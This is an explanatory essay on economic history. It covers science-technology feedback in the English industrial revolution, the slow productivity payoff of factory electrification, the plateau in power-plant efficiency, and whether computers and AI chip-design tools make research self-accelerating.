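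A language model trained largely on historical English turned each title into a list of numbers, so that a computer could measure how similar two titles were in meaning. Koschnick calculated two scores from these similarities. The first measures innovation and is high if a title resembles later work in its field more than earlier work. Suppose a book on pumps has a similarity of 0.66 to the closest technical titles of the next twenty years, and 0.60 to the closest earlier ones. Its innovation score is 0.66 ÷ 0.60 = 1.1.

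The second score measures spillovers from the other kind of knowledge. If the pump book has a similarity of 0.55 to recent scientific titles, and comparable recent technical books have a similarity of 0.50, its spillover score is also 1.1. Koschnick then tested whether titles with higher spillover scores were more innovative, allowing for their subject, year and length. The table shows the percentage change in the innovation score associated with a 1% higher spillover score.

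| Period | Spillovers from science to technology | Spillovers from technology to science |
|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | negative | about zero |
| 1720–1739 | changing sign | about zero |
| 1740–1759 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 1760–1779 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Before 1720, technical works that drew more on science were less innovative than others. From about 1740 they were more innovative, and so were scientific works that drew on technology. In 1760–1779, doubling the spillover score was associated with a 10.6% higher innovation score for technical works and an 8.3% higher one for scientific works. The timing of this shift roughly matches Mokyr's theory.

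The same pattern could appear if all books came to be written in a more similar style. Koschnick therefore repeated the test with spillovers from fourteen unrelated fields, such as poetry, drama and prophecy, and found no similar rise. Fields closer to science or technology in style, such as philosophy and law, had effects near zero. He then tried all 44 other subjects in the catalogue. None had a larger effect in 1760–1779, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if science and technology were no different from the rest. In 1740–1759, only medicine had a larger effect, and only on scientific works. The later positive results also held when an AI model rewrote every title in a plainer style.

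These checks make it unlikely that style explains the result, but Koschnick stresses that it is still a correlation. Able and well-connected authors may have read more widely and also written more influential books. Technical works by fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific society, had spillover scores about 9% higher than others. That fits Mokyr's account of how knowledge travelled, but the same gap would appear if talent explained both scores.

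The scores are also rough. For patents between 1720 and 1799, the correlation between the innovation score and the number of later citations was only 0.02, and for the following decades it was 0.07. The score measures influence rather than truth, so a book could score highly by attacking an important theory.

The part of Koschnick's data closest to industry is a set of 784 patents. Spillovers from science had no clear effect on these patents until 1760–1779, when doubling the spillover score was associated with a 9.4% higher innovation score. The link was strongest in industries such as engines, mining, metals and pottery. It was not significant in textiles, even though cotton had some of the fastest productivity growth of the industrial revolution.

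Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709 and Newcomen built his engine in 1712, when Koschnick's measure of spillovers from science to technology was still negative. The loop therefore better explains why people kept improving these inventions than why they first made them. Because the study covers only England, it can't show whether Song China or Holland lacked such a loop.

The numbers in the table show how innovation in one kind of knowledge varied with what it borrowed from the other, but not how much an innovation increased later borrowing. They therefore don't measure loop strength either. As the equation for invention showed, growth can fade even when each kind of knowledge makes work on the other more productive.

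### Other reasons growth might have lasted

If Mokyr is right, progress could stall again if secrecy or resistance to new technology cut the links between science and industry. It could also slow if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than the two kinds of knowledge could improve each other. Koschnick thinks his evidence supports the importance of ideas but is also compatible with explanations based on prices or energy.

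In his 2009 book on the industrial revolution, Allen argues that British wages were high compared with the cost of capital and fuel, so machines that saved labour by burning coal became profitable in Britain before they did elsewhere. On this view, invention could slow if labour became cheap compared with machines and energy.

Goldstone objects that Britain's high wages were mostly in London, while the cotton mills were in Lancashire and many ironworks were in the Midlands. Allen and his colleagues estimate that in 1650–1699 a labourer's income covered the cost of subsistence 3.5 times in London but only 2.0 times in the towns of southern England, slightly below the 2.2 times in China's lower Yangzi region. Amsterdam's ratio was higher than London's, at 4.3.

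However, Goldstone accepts that English towns moved well ahead of the Yangzi in the eighteenth century, when British manufacturers were adopting the new machines. His figures therefore do more to weaken the claim that England started with an advantage than the claim that prices encouraged people to use machines. He also finds it odd that a country with cheap coal would invent engines that used less of it. But coal was cheap only near where it was mined, and Cornwall's mine owners had good reason to save it.

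Wrigley argues that Britain's growth lasted because coal freed the country from the limits of plant fuel. If so, growth could stall again once energy became scarce. Clark and Jacks doubt that Britain depended so heavily on its own coal. Song China is also a problem for any explanation based on coal alone, since its ironmasters burned coal long before Britain's did.

Song China lacked a way to turn heat into motion. Goldstone counts engines that did this among the things that set Western growth after 1800 apart, along with experimental science and a culture in which craftsmen and entrepreneurs learned basic mechanics. Energy could therefore have been essential to sustained growth but not enough to start it.

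In other explanations, progress depends on institutions, the laws and customs that let inventors profit and stop rulers or guilds from suppressing their work. If so, progress can stall whenever people who stand to lose from a new technology gain the power to block it. But free trade and low taxes can't have been the institutions that mattered. Goldstone, following the historian Peer Vries, points out that Britain industrialised with tariffs, trading monopolies and the highest taxes the world had yet seen, and turned to free trade only around 1850.

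Goldstone thinks Britain was the only country where all the necessary conditions came together, including skilled engineers, inventors free to profit from their work, a manageable workforce and a scientific view of nature. He criticises historians who start from the known outcome and look for an earlier difference to explain it. If China had industrialised first, he suggests, they could have blamed constant wars for holding Europe back.

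The same criticism applies to his own list. Only one country industrialised first, so it is hard to tell which of its features were necessary. His account also leaves open whether growth still depends on all these conditions or needed them only to start. If it still depends on them, losing any one could stop growth.

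## How did electricity spread and improve, and where did it level off?

Electric power came from the kind of exchange between science and industry that Mokyr describes. In 1831 the English scientist Michael Faraday found that moving a magnet near a coil of wire produces a current. Engineers took about forty years to turn this into a practical generator, and in 1882 Thomas Edison began selling electricity from a central station in New York. At least one factory was probably running machinery on electricity by 1883, but there was no large rise in American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

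### From one engine to a motor on each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the reports of engineers who took part to describe how factories changed to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. Turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

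At first, manufacturers put a large motor where the engine had been. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some factories changed to "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%, partly because workers could switch off any group they didn't need. "Unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts, became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

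The energy savings mattered little. Fuel or purchased electricity made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's product, so cutting that expense by a quarter lowered total cost by less than 1%. Yet in 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who said their output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The manufacturers made these estimates themselves and chose to present them at engineers' meetings, so disappointing results may have gone unreported.

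The larger gain came from rearranging the work. Without shafts, manufacturers could place machines in the order of production, so workers spent less time carrying material. Overhead cranes could move through the space that belts had filled. Lighting improved, oil no longer dripped from the ceiling, and machines ran at steadier speeds. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

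A manufacturer usually needed a new factory to get all these benefits. Old buildings had several storeys and heavy frames because they had to hold up the shafts and keep machines close to the engine. A factory designed for unit drive could be a light, single-storey building with room for a continuous flow of material. The motors were expensive too. A motor that drove a group of machines could be fairly small, since the machines rarely all needed full power at once. Separate motors had to handle each machine's maximum load, so their total capacity was often five to seven times as large. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and as late as 1928 a textbook described built-in motors as only a trend.

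### Why it took forty years

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The economic historian Paul David used this history in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900, two decades after Edison's lamp, according to the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

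David argued that a new technology adds most to productivity growth after it has spread more than halfway. When only 5% of factories have a new system, even rapid adoption barely raises average national productivity. By one measure, computers provided about 14% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1990, roughly the share that electric drive had reached in factories soon after 1900. The parallel was a reason not to write computers off in 1990, but it didn't guarantee a productivity surge, and David warned against using it as a forecast.

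Productivity growth in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause must have been something that most factories shared. They argue that the surge came late mainly because old factories still worked too well to scrap. Electricity from utilities also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–17.

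The US labour market was changing too. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade before, after adjusting for inflation. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright think the productivity surge needed both electricity and this change in the labour market. Britain and Japan also electrified their factories, and their productivity growth sped up, but by less. Manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year in Britain in 1924–37 and by 4.3% a year in Japan in the 1920s. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, by Ristuccia and Solomou, compared the use of factory electricity in five countries, including these three, and found no general productivity bonus.

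### What individual factories gained

David had only national figures for whole industries. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Electrified mills had 12% higher total factor productivity than the others, but better managers might have been quicker to electrify. Damron therefore compared each mill with itself before and after the change, and found that total factor productivity rose 9% and output per worker rose 10%.

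Several details support David's account. Reorganisation is the most likely cause of the gain, because extra machinery and power explain little of it, and the mills did not add night shifts or make better cloth. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced more per worker than those that kept some steam or water power, although this comparison doesn't account for differences in management. Mills with waterwheels, which had already paid for their power source, were slower to change than mills with steam engines.

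A gain of 9% is still small beside the national surge, in which growth of 5.3% a year added up to 68% over a decade. If a quarter of American industry electrified in the 1920s and gained 9%, the national average would rise by only about 2%. Damron's figure may miss much of the benefit, because it leaves out the advantage of factories that were electric from the start and doesn't count a switch from group drive to unit drive as a change. Growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the surge in manufacturing to electricity, but the evidence from the mills alone doesn't support so large a share. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, also reject the idea that spillovers from electricity drove productivity growth across the American economy between 1899 and 1941.

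*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) also challenges David, on the reason for the delay. It concludes that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable power rather than the difficulty of reorganising. The study covers 156 industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines were short, so factories near hydroelectric plants got cheap electricity first, and industries that used a lot of power had most to gain from it. Within 70 km of a plant, output per worker in these industries rose relative to other industries by an extra 4% by 1900 and 11% by 1920. Factories there also changed their workforce and used more capital within about ten years. When industries are compared nationally, without regard to location, the same data show no clear benefit until 1930.

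The evidence for 1900 is the weakest part of this argument. The main measure counts hydroelectric plants that existed by 1912, some of which were not yet running in 1900. Counting only those that were running made the results much noisier, though gains still appeared by 1920. Even so, factory owners could hardly redesign their buildings around electricity that no one nearby was selling. In North Carolina, too, being close to a hydroelectric plant made factories more likely to electrify, but only within 30 km. The spread of power lines probably set the earliest date at which a district could change, and the age of its factories probably determined how much longer it waited.

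### Bigger turbines and cheaper power

Factories bought more electricity as it became cheaper, and their purchases helped make it cheaper still. In 1909, manufacturers generated their own power for 64% of their motors, but by 1919 they bought power from utilities for 57% of them.

The steam turbine accounted for most of the improvement. Steam flows through rings of blades and spins a shaft directly, with no heavy piston to stop and reverse on every stroke. A turbine can therefore run much faster than a piston engine and drive a smaller, cheaper generator. General Electric Review (1910) compared two power stations of similar capacity. The one with turbines spent about a quarter as much on labour and 80% as much on coal, and its total operating cost was less than 65% of the other's. General Electric published the journal and sold turbines, but it reported these figures as results from actual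 operation.

Turbines also became cheaper per unit of power as they got larger. By a common engineering rule of thumb, doubling a plant's capacity raises its cost by only about half, which cuts the cost per kilowatt by about a quarter. To use bigger turbines, utilities needed more customers. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's Commonwealth Edison, bought up small utilities and served their customers from larger stations. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them free of charge. Factories were especially good customers because they used power during the day, when generators built for evening lighting would otherwise have stood idle.

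An example with invented figures shows how strong this loop might be. Suppose that a 1% increase in the size of generating units lowers their cost per kilowatt by 0.4%, that this cost makes up 40% of the price of electricity, and that a 1% fall in price raises demand by 1.5%. If utilities enlarge their units in step with demand, the loop strength is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.24, and a 10% rise in demand would grow to about 13%. This loop is several times stronger than the one between coal and pumping engines, but its strength is still well below one, so continued growth would depend on outside causes such as rising incomes, new appliances and hotter steam.

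### Aluminium, steel and grinding wheels

Cheap electricity also helped produce materials that the power system itself used. Aluminium makers use a large electric current to separate the metal from its ore. The process dates from 1886, and within a decade the price of aluminium fell from several dollars a pound to less than one. In 1895, the main American producer was among the first customers for hydroelectric power from Niagara Falls, and utilities later used aluminium cables for their long-distance lines.

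Electric furnaces at Niagara also made silicon carbide, an abrasive hard enough to grind tough steel accurately. Other electric furnaces made the silicon alloy that steelmakers added to the iron cores of transformers, the devices that raise and lower voltage, so that the cores wasted much less power as heat. Better steel let toolmakers build stronger machine tools, often with a place for a motor.

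These loops did little to make electricity cheaper. If electricity is 30% of the cost of aluminium and aluminium is 2% of the cost of supplying electricity, the loop strength is 0.006. The materials mattered more for the designs they made possible, as with Watt's cylinder, but nobody has a good measure of that effect.

### A plateau in the 1960s

The table's efficiency and price figures come from official American statistics, which are rougher before 1950. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that plants burning coal, oil or gas turned into electricity. Prices are averages for homes.

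| Year | Average efficiency | Largest steam-turbine unit burning these fuels (megawatts) | Price per kilowatt-hour in 2025 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902–03 | 4% | 5 | $6.00 |
| 1930 | 17% | 208 | $1.20 |
| 1950 | 24% | 208 | $0.38 |
| 1965 | 33% | 1,000 | $0.24 |
| 1985 | 33% | 1,300 | $0.22 |
| 2000 | 33% | 1,300 | $0.15 |
| 2023–25 | 40% | 1,300 | $0.17 |

Efficiency rose eightfold in about sixty years and then stopped rising for nearly forty. The historian Richard Hirsh calls this halt "technological stasis" in *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989). He argues that the industry ran into technical barriers before the energy crisis of the 1970s, and that its managers were slow to notice.

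Thermodynamics limits how efficiently a steam plant can turn heat into electricity. Carnot's formula gives a maximum of 63% for steam at 540°C and a condenser at 30°C, but the plant takes in much of its heat at the lower temperature at which water boils, so its realistic ideal is a little under 50%. Improvements also saved less fuel as efficiency rose. Going from 4% to 24% cut the fuel needed for a kilowatt-hour by 83%, while going from 24% to 33% cut the remaining fuel use by only 27%.

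Engineers reached the limits of their metals well before the physical limit on efficiency. Above about 565°C, ordinary boiler steels weaken and corrode, and the alloys that can withstand the heat cost far more. The Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, which opened around 1960, was designed for steam at 649°C and turned about 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity. Its operators lowered the temperature and pressure after trouble with its metal parts, and other American utilities settled for steam at around 540°C. The American plateau was partly a matter of cost, because coal was so cheap that the fuel savings didn't justify the expensive alloys. Engineers later went further in countries where fuel was more expensive. A Danish coal plant that opened in 1998 reached about 47%, though cold seawater helped and the method of measurement gives slightly higher figures than the American one.

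Poor reliability ended the growth in unit size. Hirsh explains that until the 1950s, manufacturers usually ran one generation of machines for several years before designing a larger one. As utilities demanded bigger units, manufacturers began to extrapolate from designs they had hardly tested. New York's 1,000-megawatt unit, nicknamed "Big Allis", broke down in the summer of 1970, when the city was already short of power. Large units often failed more than small ones, and utilities needed more spare capacity to cover for them. In the example above, the loop breaks once a larger unit is no longer cheaper, because the first link falls to zero.

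Regulation and fuel prices came too late to have caused the plateau in efficiency. Average efficiency had stopped rising by about 1965, before the main federal law on air pollution (1970) and the oil embargo (1973). They do help explain why prices, which fell during the 1960s to about 18 cents in 1970, were back up to about 23 cents by 1982. Fuel cost more, equipment that cleaned the smoke used some of a plant's output, high interest rates made construction expensive, and many nuclear plants went far over budget. An older kind of regulation added to the problem, because state commissions let utilities earn a set return on what they invested, which gave them little reason to stop building.

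The loop then ran in reverse. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and utilities had ordered plants expecting this to continue. Higher prices and a weaker economy cut growth to less than half that rate. Customers had to pay for plants they didn't need, which raised prices further.

### What gas turbines changed

A combined-cycle plant gets around the limits of steam by using the same heat twice. Burning gas drives a turbine directly, and the hot exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine. If the gas turbine turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam turbine recovers 35% of what is left, the total is:

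0.40 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 61%

The gas enters the first turbine at around 1,500°C, far hotter than any steam plant could run. The blades survive because they are hollow and cooling air flows through them, a method that came largely from jet engines. Air forces paid for much of that research, so this improvement, like the boring of Watt's cylinders, came partly from work on weapons.

Combined-cycle plants also removed the old advantage of large plants. A company could build a plant of a few hundred megawatts in two or three years with factory-built turbines. These plants spread in the United States after Congress lifted restrictions on burning gas in 1987 and opened the market to independent producers in 1992. Cheap shale gas encouraged more construction after 2008. By the mid-2020s, gas supplied about 40% of American electricity.

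The best combined-cycle plants now exceed 60% efficiency, by the same generous measure used for the Danish coal plant. The average American combined-cycle plant is about 45% efficient, since many are older or often run at part load, and the average coal plant is still at about 32%. The rise in national efficiency since 2000 came mostly from replacing coal plants with gas plants, so it will slow as fewer coal plants remain.

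Electricity prices have not resumed their earlier decline, even though generation has become cheaper. American homes paid about 17 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2025, close to the 1970 price after adjusting for inflation, and prices had risen faster than inflation since 2021. Roughly two-fifths of the price now covers power lines and other delivery costs. If fuel makes up a quarter of the price, a plant that burned 10% less fuel would save a household about 2.5%, which a few years of rising grid spending could cancel out.

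## Do computers make better computers?

Computers can do some of the engineering needed to build better computers. Engineers use them to design new chips, test the chips before they are made and run the factories that make them. Coal, steel and electricity also helped engineers build better machines, but they could not do any of the engineering. That makes computing a more promising place to look for self-sustaining acceleration than steam or electricity.

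A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electric circuit. Its basic part is the transistor, a switch controlled by an electric signal. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Its designers drew the circuit by hand and cut the pattern into sheets of red film, which the factory photographed at a reduced size. Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. Drawing them by hand, at one per second without a break, would take about 6,600 years.

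### Software between the engineer and the silicon

Even with enough people to draw all the transistors, nobody could work out by hand where they should go. Longer wires delay signals, and on a chip that runs at 3 gigahertz, each step of a calculation must finish within a third of a billionth of a second. Moving one block of circuits to shorten a wire lengthens other wires, and may leave no room for those wires.

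Engineers therefore describe what the circuit should do, using a language that looks much like computer code. One program turns the description into a network of simple circuits. Other programs position each circuit, route the wires through a dozen or more layers of metal, and check that every signal will arrive in time. The industry calls this electronic design automation.

Engineers also simulate a chip before having it made, because design flaws can't be repaired in a finished chip. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly because one of its internal tables lacked a few entries. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. The company then made more use of software that proves mathematically that a circuit works as intended.

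The factory needs computers too. It prints the circuit by projecting light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Many of the details are narrower than the wavelength of the light, so the image blurs. Software calculates a distorted mask whose blurred image will have the shape the engineers want. Nvidia, which sells chips for this job, says the calculations for one chip's masks take 30 million hours or more of ordinary processor time. The silicon then goes through a thousand or so steps over about three months, while computers choose its route and adjust each machine using measurements from earlier batches.

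The cost loop between computers and chips is probably weak. If computing were 5% of the cost of making chips, and chips were half the cost of computing, the loop strength would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, less than for coal and pumping engines. But cost shares leave out most of the value of computers, as they did for the pump in a flooded mine, because nobody could make a modern chip without computers at any price. The more important question is whether better computers made chip research productive enough to speed up.

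### A trillionfold improvement

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus compares the inflation-adjusted cost of doing a standard set of operations by hand and on different machines. He finds that performance has improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times over hand calculation, depending on the standard used.

Hardly any of this gain came before the Second World War. An older version of the paper, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimates perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the war, then average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. That is a doubling about every 19 months and a total increase by a factor of about 400 billion.

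The timing suggests that the feedback loop did not start this growth. It began when engineers replaced mechanical parts with electrical relays and then vacuum tubes, before there were chips or software for designing them. The loop could have helped later. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* puts Nordhaus's rate for the 1980s and 1990s at about a tenfold gain every four years, or 78% a year. Design software spread in those decades, but research spending also rose.

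Moore's law is a narrower claim about the number of transistors on a chip, and does not directly cover speed or the price of a calculation. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. For a long time speed and price improved along with transistor counts, because smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power. That ended around 2005, when shrinking transistors stopped cutting their power use enough to keep faster chips cool. Processors already ran at over 3 gigahertz then, and the fastest today run at about 6.

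It is not a law of nature either. Chip companies used the doubling as a target and spent whatever was needed to reach it.

### Eighteen times the effort

The software engineer Ramez Naam, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, described Intel in 2010 as a company that improves itself. Its engineers use computers built with its faster chips to design the next ones. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as it got bigger, and Naam concluded that such a loop need not lead to runaway growth.

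A company's growth can slow for many reasons, such as running out of customers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) asked the more precise question of how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at the same percentage rate. Details are from their 2017 working paper.

They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by research effort. To measure effort, they divide spending on research by the average income of American men with a university degree. A company that spends $10 million when such men earn an average of $50,000 has 200 "effective researchers", even if part of the money went on equipment. This measure also partly adjusts for ability, since a less able researcher should earn less and so count for less.

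For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of factory equipment. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, which is the figure Jones reports. The growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, so research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year.

The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Semiconductor patents made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so its later research may have had largely little to do with transistors. Counting each firm's spending in proportion to its semiconductor patents lowers the rise in effort to eightfold. Counting Intel alone raises it to 347-fold, but that figure is misleading because in 1971 Intel was a new company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

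Bloom and colleagues then looked at other fields. The table gives some of their results. The last column gives φ from the growth equation, assuming that twice the effort yields twice the progress.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −6.2 |
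| Cotton yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | −1.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Sales of 469 firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | −0.1 |
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | −2.4 |

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research productivity generally declined, but cotton is a partial exception. Its research productivity rose by 1.3% a year if the measure includes research on pests and weeds as well as seeds.

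For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts new drugs and years of life saved, because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. For particular diseases, it measures research effort by the number of scientific publications. In 1985 each publication about a clinical trial for cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. But research productivity in cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

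Data on firms provide a check on whether these cases are typical. Among 469 listed American companies with figures for three decades, only 12% got more sales growth out of each researcher over time. The main sample left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, which could have distorted the result, but research productivity still fell six- to eightfold under looser inclusion rules.

### How doubling continued with φ below one

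On the same assumption about effort, the growth rate is R ÷ A^(1−φ), where R is research effort and A is the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, 21.5 doublings multiplied A by about 3 million. The growth rate stayed the same while R rose 18-fold, so A^(1−φ) must have risen 18-fold as well:

(3 million)^(1−φ) = 18, which gives 1 − φ ≈ 0.19 and φ ≈ 0.81

The same equation gives an idea of what would have happened if the industry had kept its research effort at the level of 1971. With φ at 0.8, transistor counts would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of 3 million-fold, and growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9%. (Economists use 35% for a doubling every two years because they compound continuously. Compounded once a year, it is 41%.)

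Better computers were already helping researchers throughout this period. The research budgets that Bloom and colleagues counted paid for computers and design software as well as people, and those tools improved enormously. Their contribution is included in the φ of 0.8, though nobody has worked out how large it is. It wasn't enough to keep growth steady without more researchers, let alone to make it accelerate.

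By this measure, chips are still the best case in the table. Their research productivity fell quickly because companies expanded research so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest companies did this because better chips were useful almost everywhere. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

### Are the measures any good?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, first object to Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, a researcher in 2014 was about 64,000 times as productive as one in 1971.

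Both calculations are correct. With φ between zero and one, each researcher adds more transistors than before but a smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit and that they chose percentage growth because it is what raises living standards. Percentage growth is also the right measure for judging self-sustaining acceleration, which is about growth rates. But that choice makes their paper's title misleading, and they suggest a more accurate one, "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

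Guzey and colleagues also doubt the 18-fold figure. They start from the eightfold estimate, halve it because semiconductor research now covers things like solar cells and sensors, and divide by four because the most talented people may have gone into software. This leaves no rise in research effort. They made up both adjustments to show how much the result depends on them, and they say they find a constant number of researchers implausible. The estimate of φ varies less than the estimate of effort. It is 0.86 if effort rose eightfold and 0.61 if effort rose 352-fold, the largest of all the estimates.

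Allowing for duplicated work also changes φ only slightly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accounts for duplication by setting λ, the exponent on research effort, to ¾. For chips, that would raise φ from 0.81 to about 0.85.

The result for the whole economy is weaker because it relies on total factor productivity, which is a poor measure of invention because it falls during recessions. Guzey and colleagues point out that American total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

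Researchers may also have become less able on average. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates from earnings data that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, as the share of the workforce in research tripled. That share can't keep rising, so this part of the decline should end. Allowing for this raises the paper's forecast of long-run income growth by half a percentage point a year, but φ stays below one.

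The newest challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), counts inventions directly. It followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from the paper's 2025 version. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50% since 1977, though the data are too noisy to rule out no change. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, had tripled per dollar of research spending.

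Patents are also an imperfect count of inventions, since a company can split one invention into several patents. Fort and colleagues also find that firms grow less than they used to for a given growth in patents, so research still produces less growth than before. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which better firms no longer win customers from worse ones. That could explain much of the slowdown in national productivity, but it is a less natural explanation for chips, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on which company sells the most.

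### Denser, but no longer much cheaper

Moore's law has slowed since Bloom and colleagues' data end. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its "5-nanometre" chips in 2020 and its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025. (The names no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip.) By TSMC's figures, a typical mix of circuits became about 1.3 times as dense from the 5- to the 3-nanometre generation, and 1.15 times as dense again from the 3- to the 2-nanometre generation. Density therefore rose by about 50% in over five years, when doubling every two years would have increased it more than sixfold.

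Transistor counts have grown faster than density because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. The B200 has two pieces, each about as large as the printing equipment allows, so the buyer pays for twice as much silicon.

The price of a transistor has almost stopped falling. Press reports put TSMC's price for a wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips, at about $17,000 for the 5-nanometre process and $30,000 for the 2-nanometre one. The 2-nanometre wafer holds 50% more transistors, so each transistor costs about 18% more, or roughly the same after inflation. These prices are for new processes and include TSMC's profit, so the trend in manufacturing cost may be somewhat better.

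The rising cost of factories explains part of it. A leading chip factory cost one or two billion dollars in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion or more now. The newest machines for printing circuits onto chips sell for nearly $400 million each. About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and three do today.

Much of the recent improvement in computing has come from chips that do fewer kinds of work. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said a single Nvidia chip could run AI models a thousand times faster than one could ten years earlier. He attributed a factor of only 2.5 to smaller transistors, 16 to using shorter, less precise numbers, 12.5 to doing more arithmetic per instruction, and 2 to skipping zeros. The largest of these gains can't continue indefinitely, because engineers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4 and can't go below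 1.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) takes specialised chips and rented cloud computers into account, and finds that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. The decline continued as the gains from shrinking transistors dwindled, but it slowed even though chip designers had better computers than ever.

### AI as a chip designer

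The best-known and most disputed use of AI in chip design is arranging a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, which engineers have to place before the smaller circuits. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could do this in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. The system, later called AlphaChip, placed one block at a time and learned by trial and error from a score for the layout. Google has used it on several generations of its own AI chips, and reported in 2024 that on one of them it had shortened the wires by 6.2% compared with the experts' layout.

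A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the result and found in 2023 that Google's public code generally did no better than commercial software or simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Google replied that the group had skipped the step in which the system practises on other chips, and had used far less computing power. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) uses a stronger version of simulated annealing and also tests Google's later release. It reports that nobody has yet confirmed that the practice step helps or that the method works at larger scale.

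Google's use of the system in real products is good evidence that it works well enough to be worth having, but not that it beats the alternatives, since outsiders can't run the same comparison on Google's chips. Wire length is also only one factor in a good layout. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists power supply and room for the wiring among the others, so a 6.2% reduction in wire length may improve the chip by much less than 6.2%.

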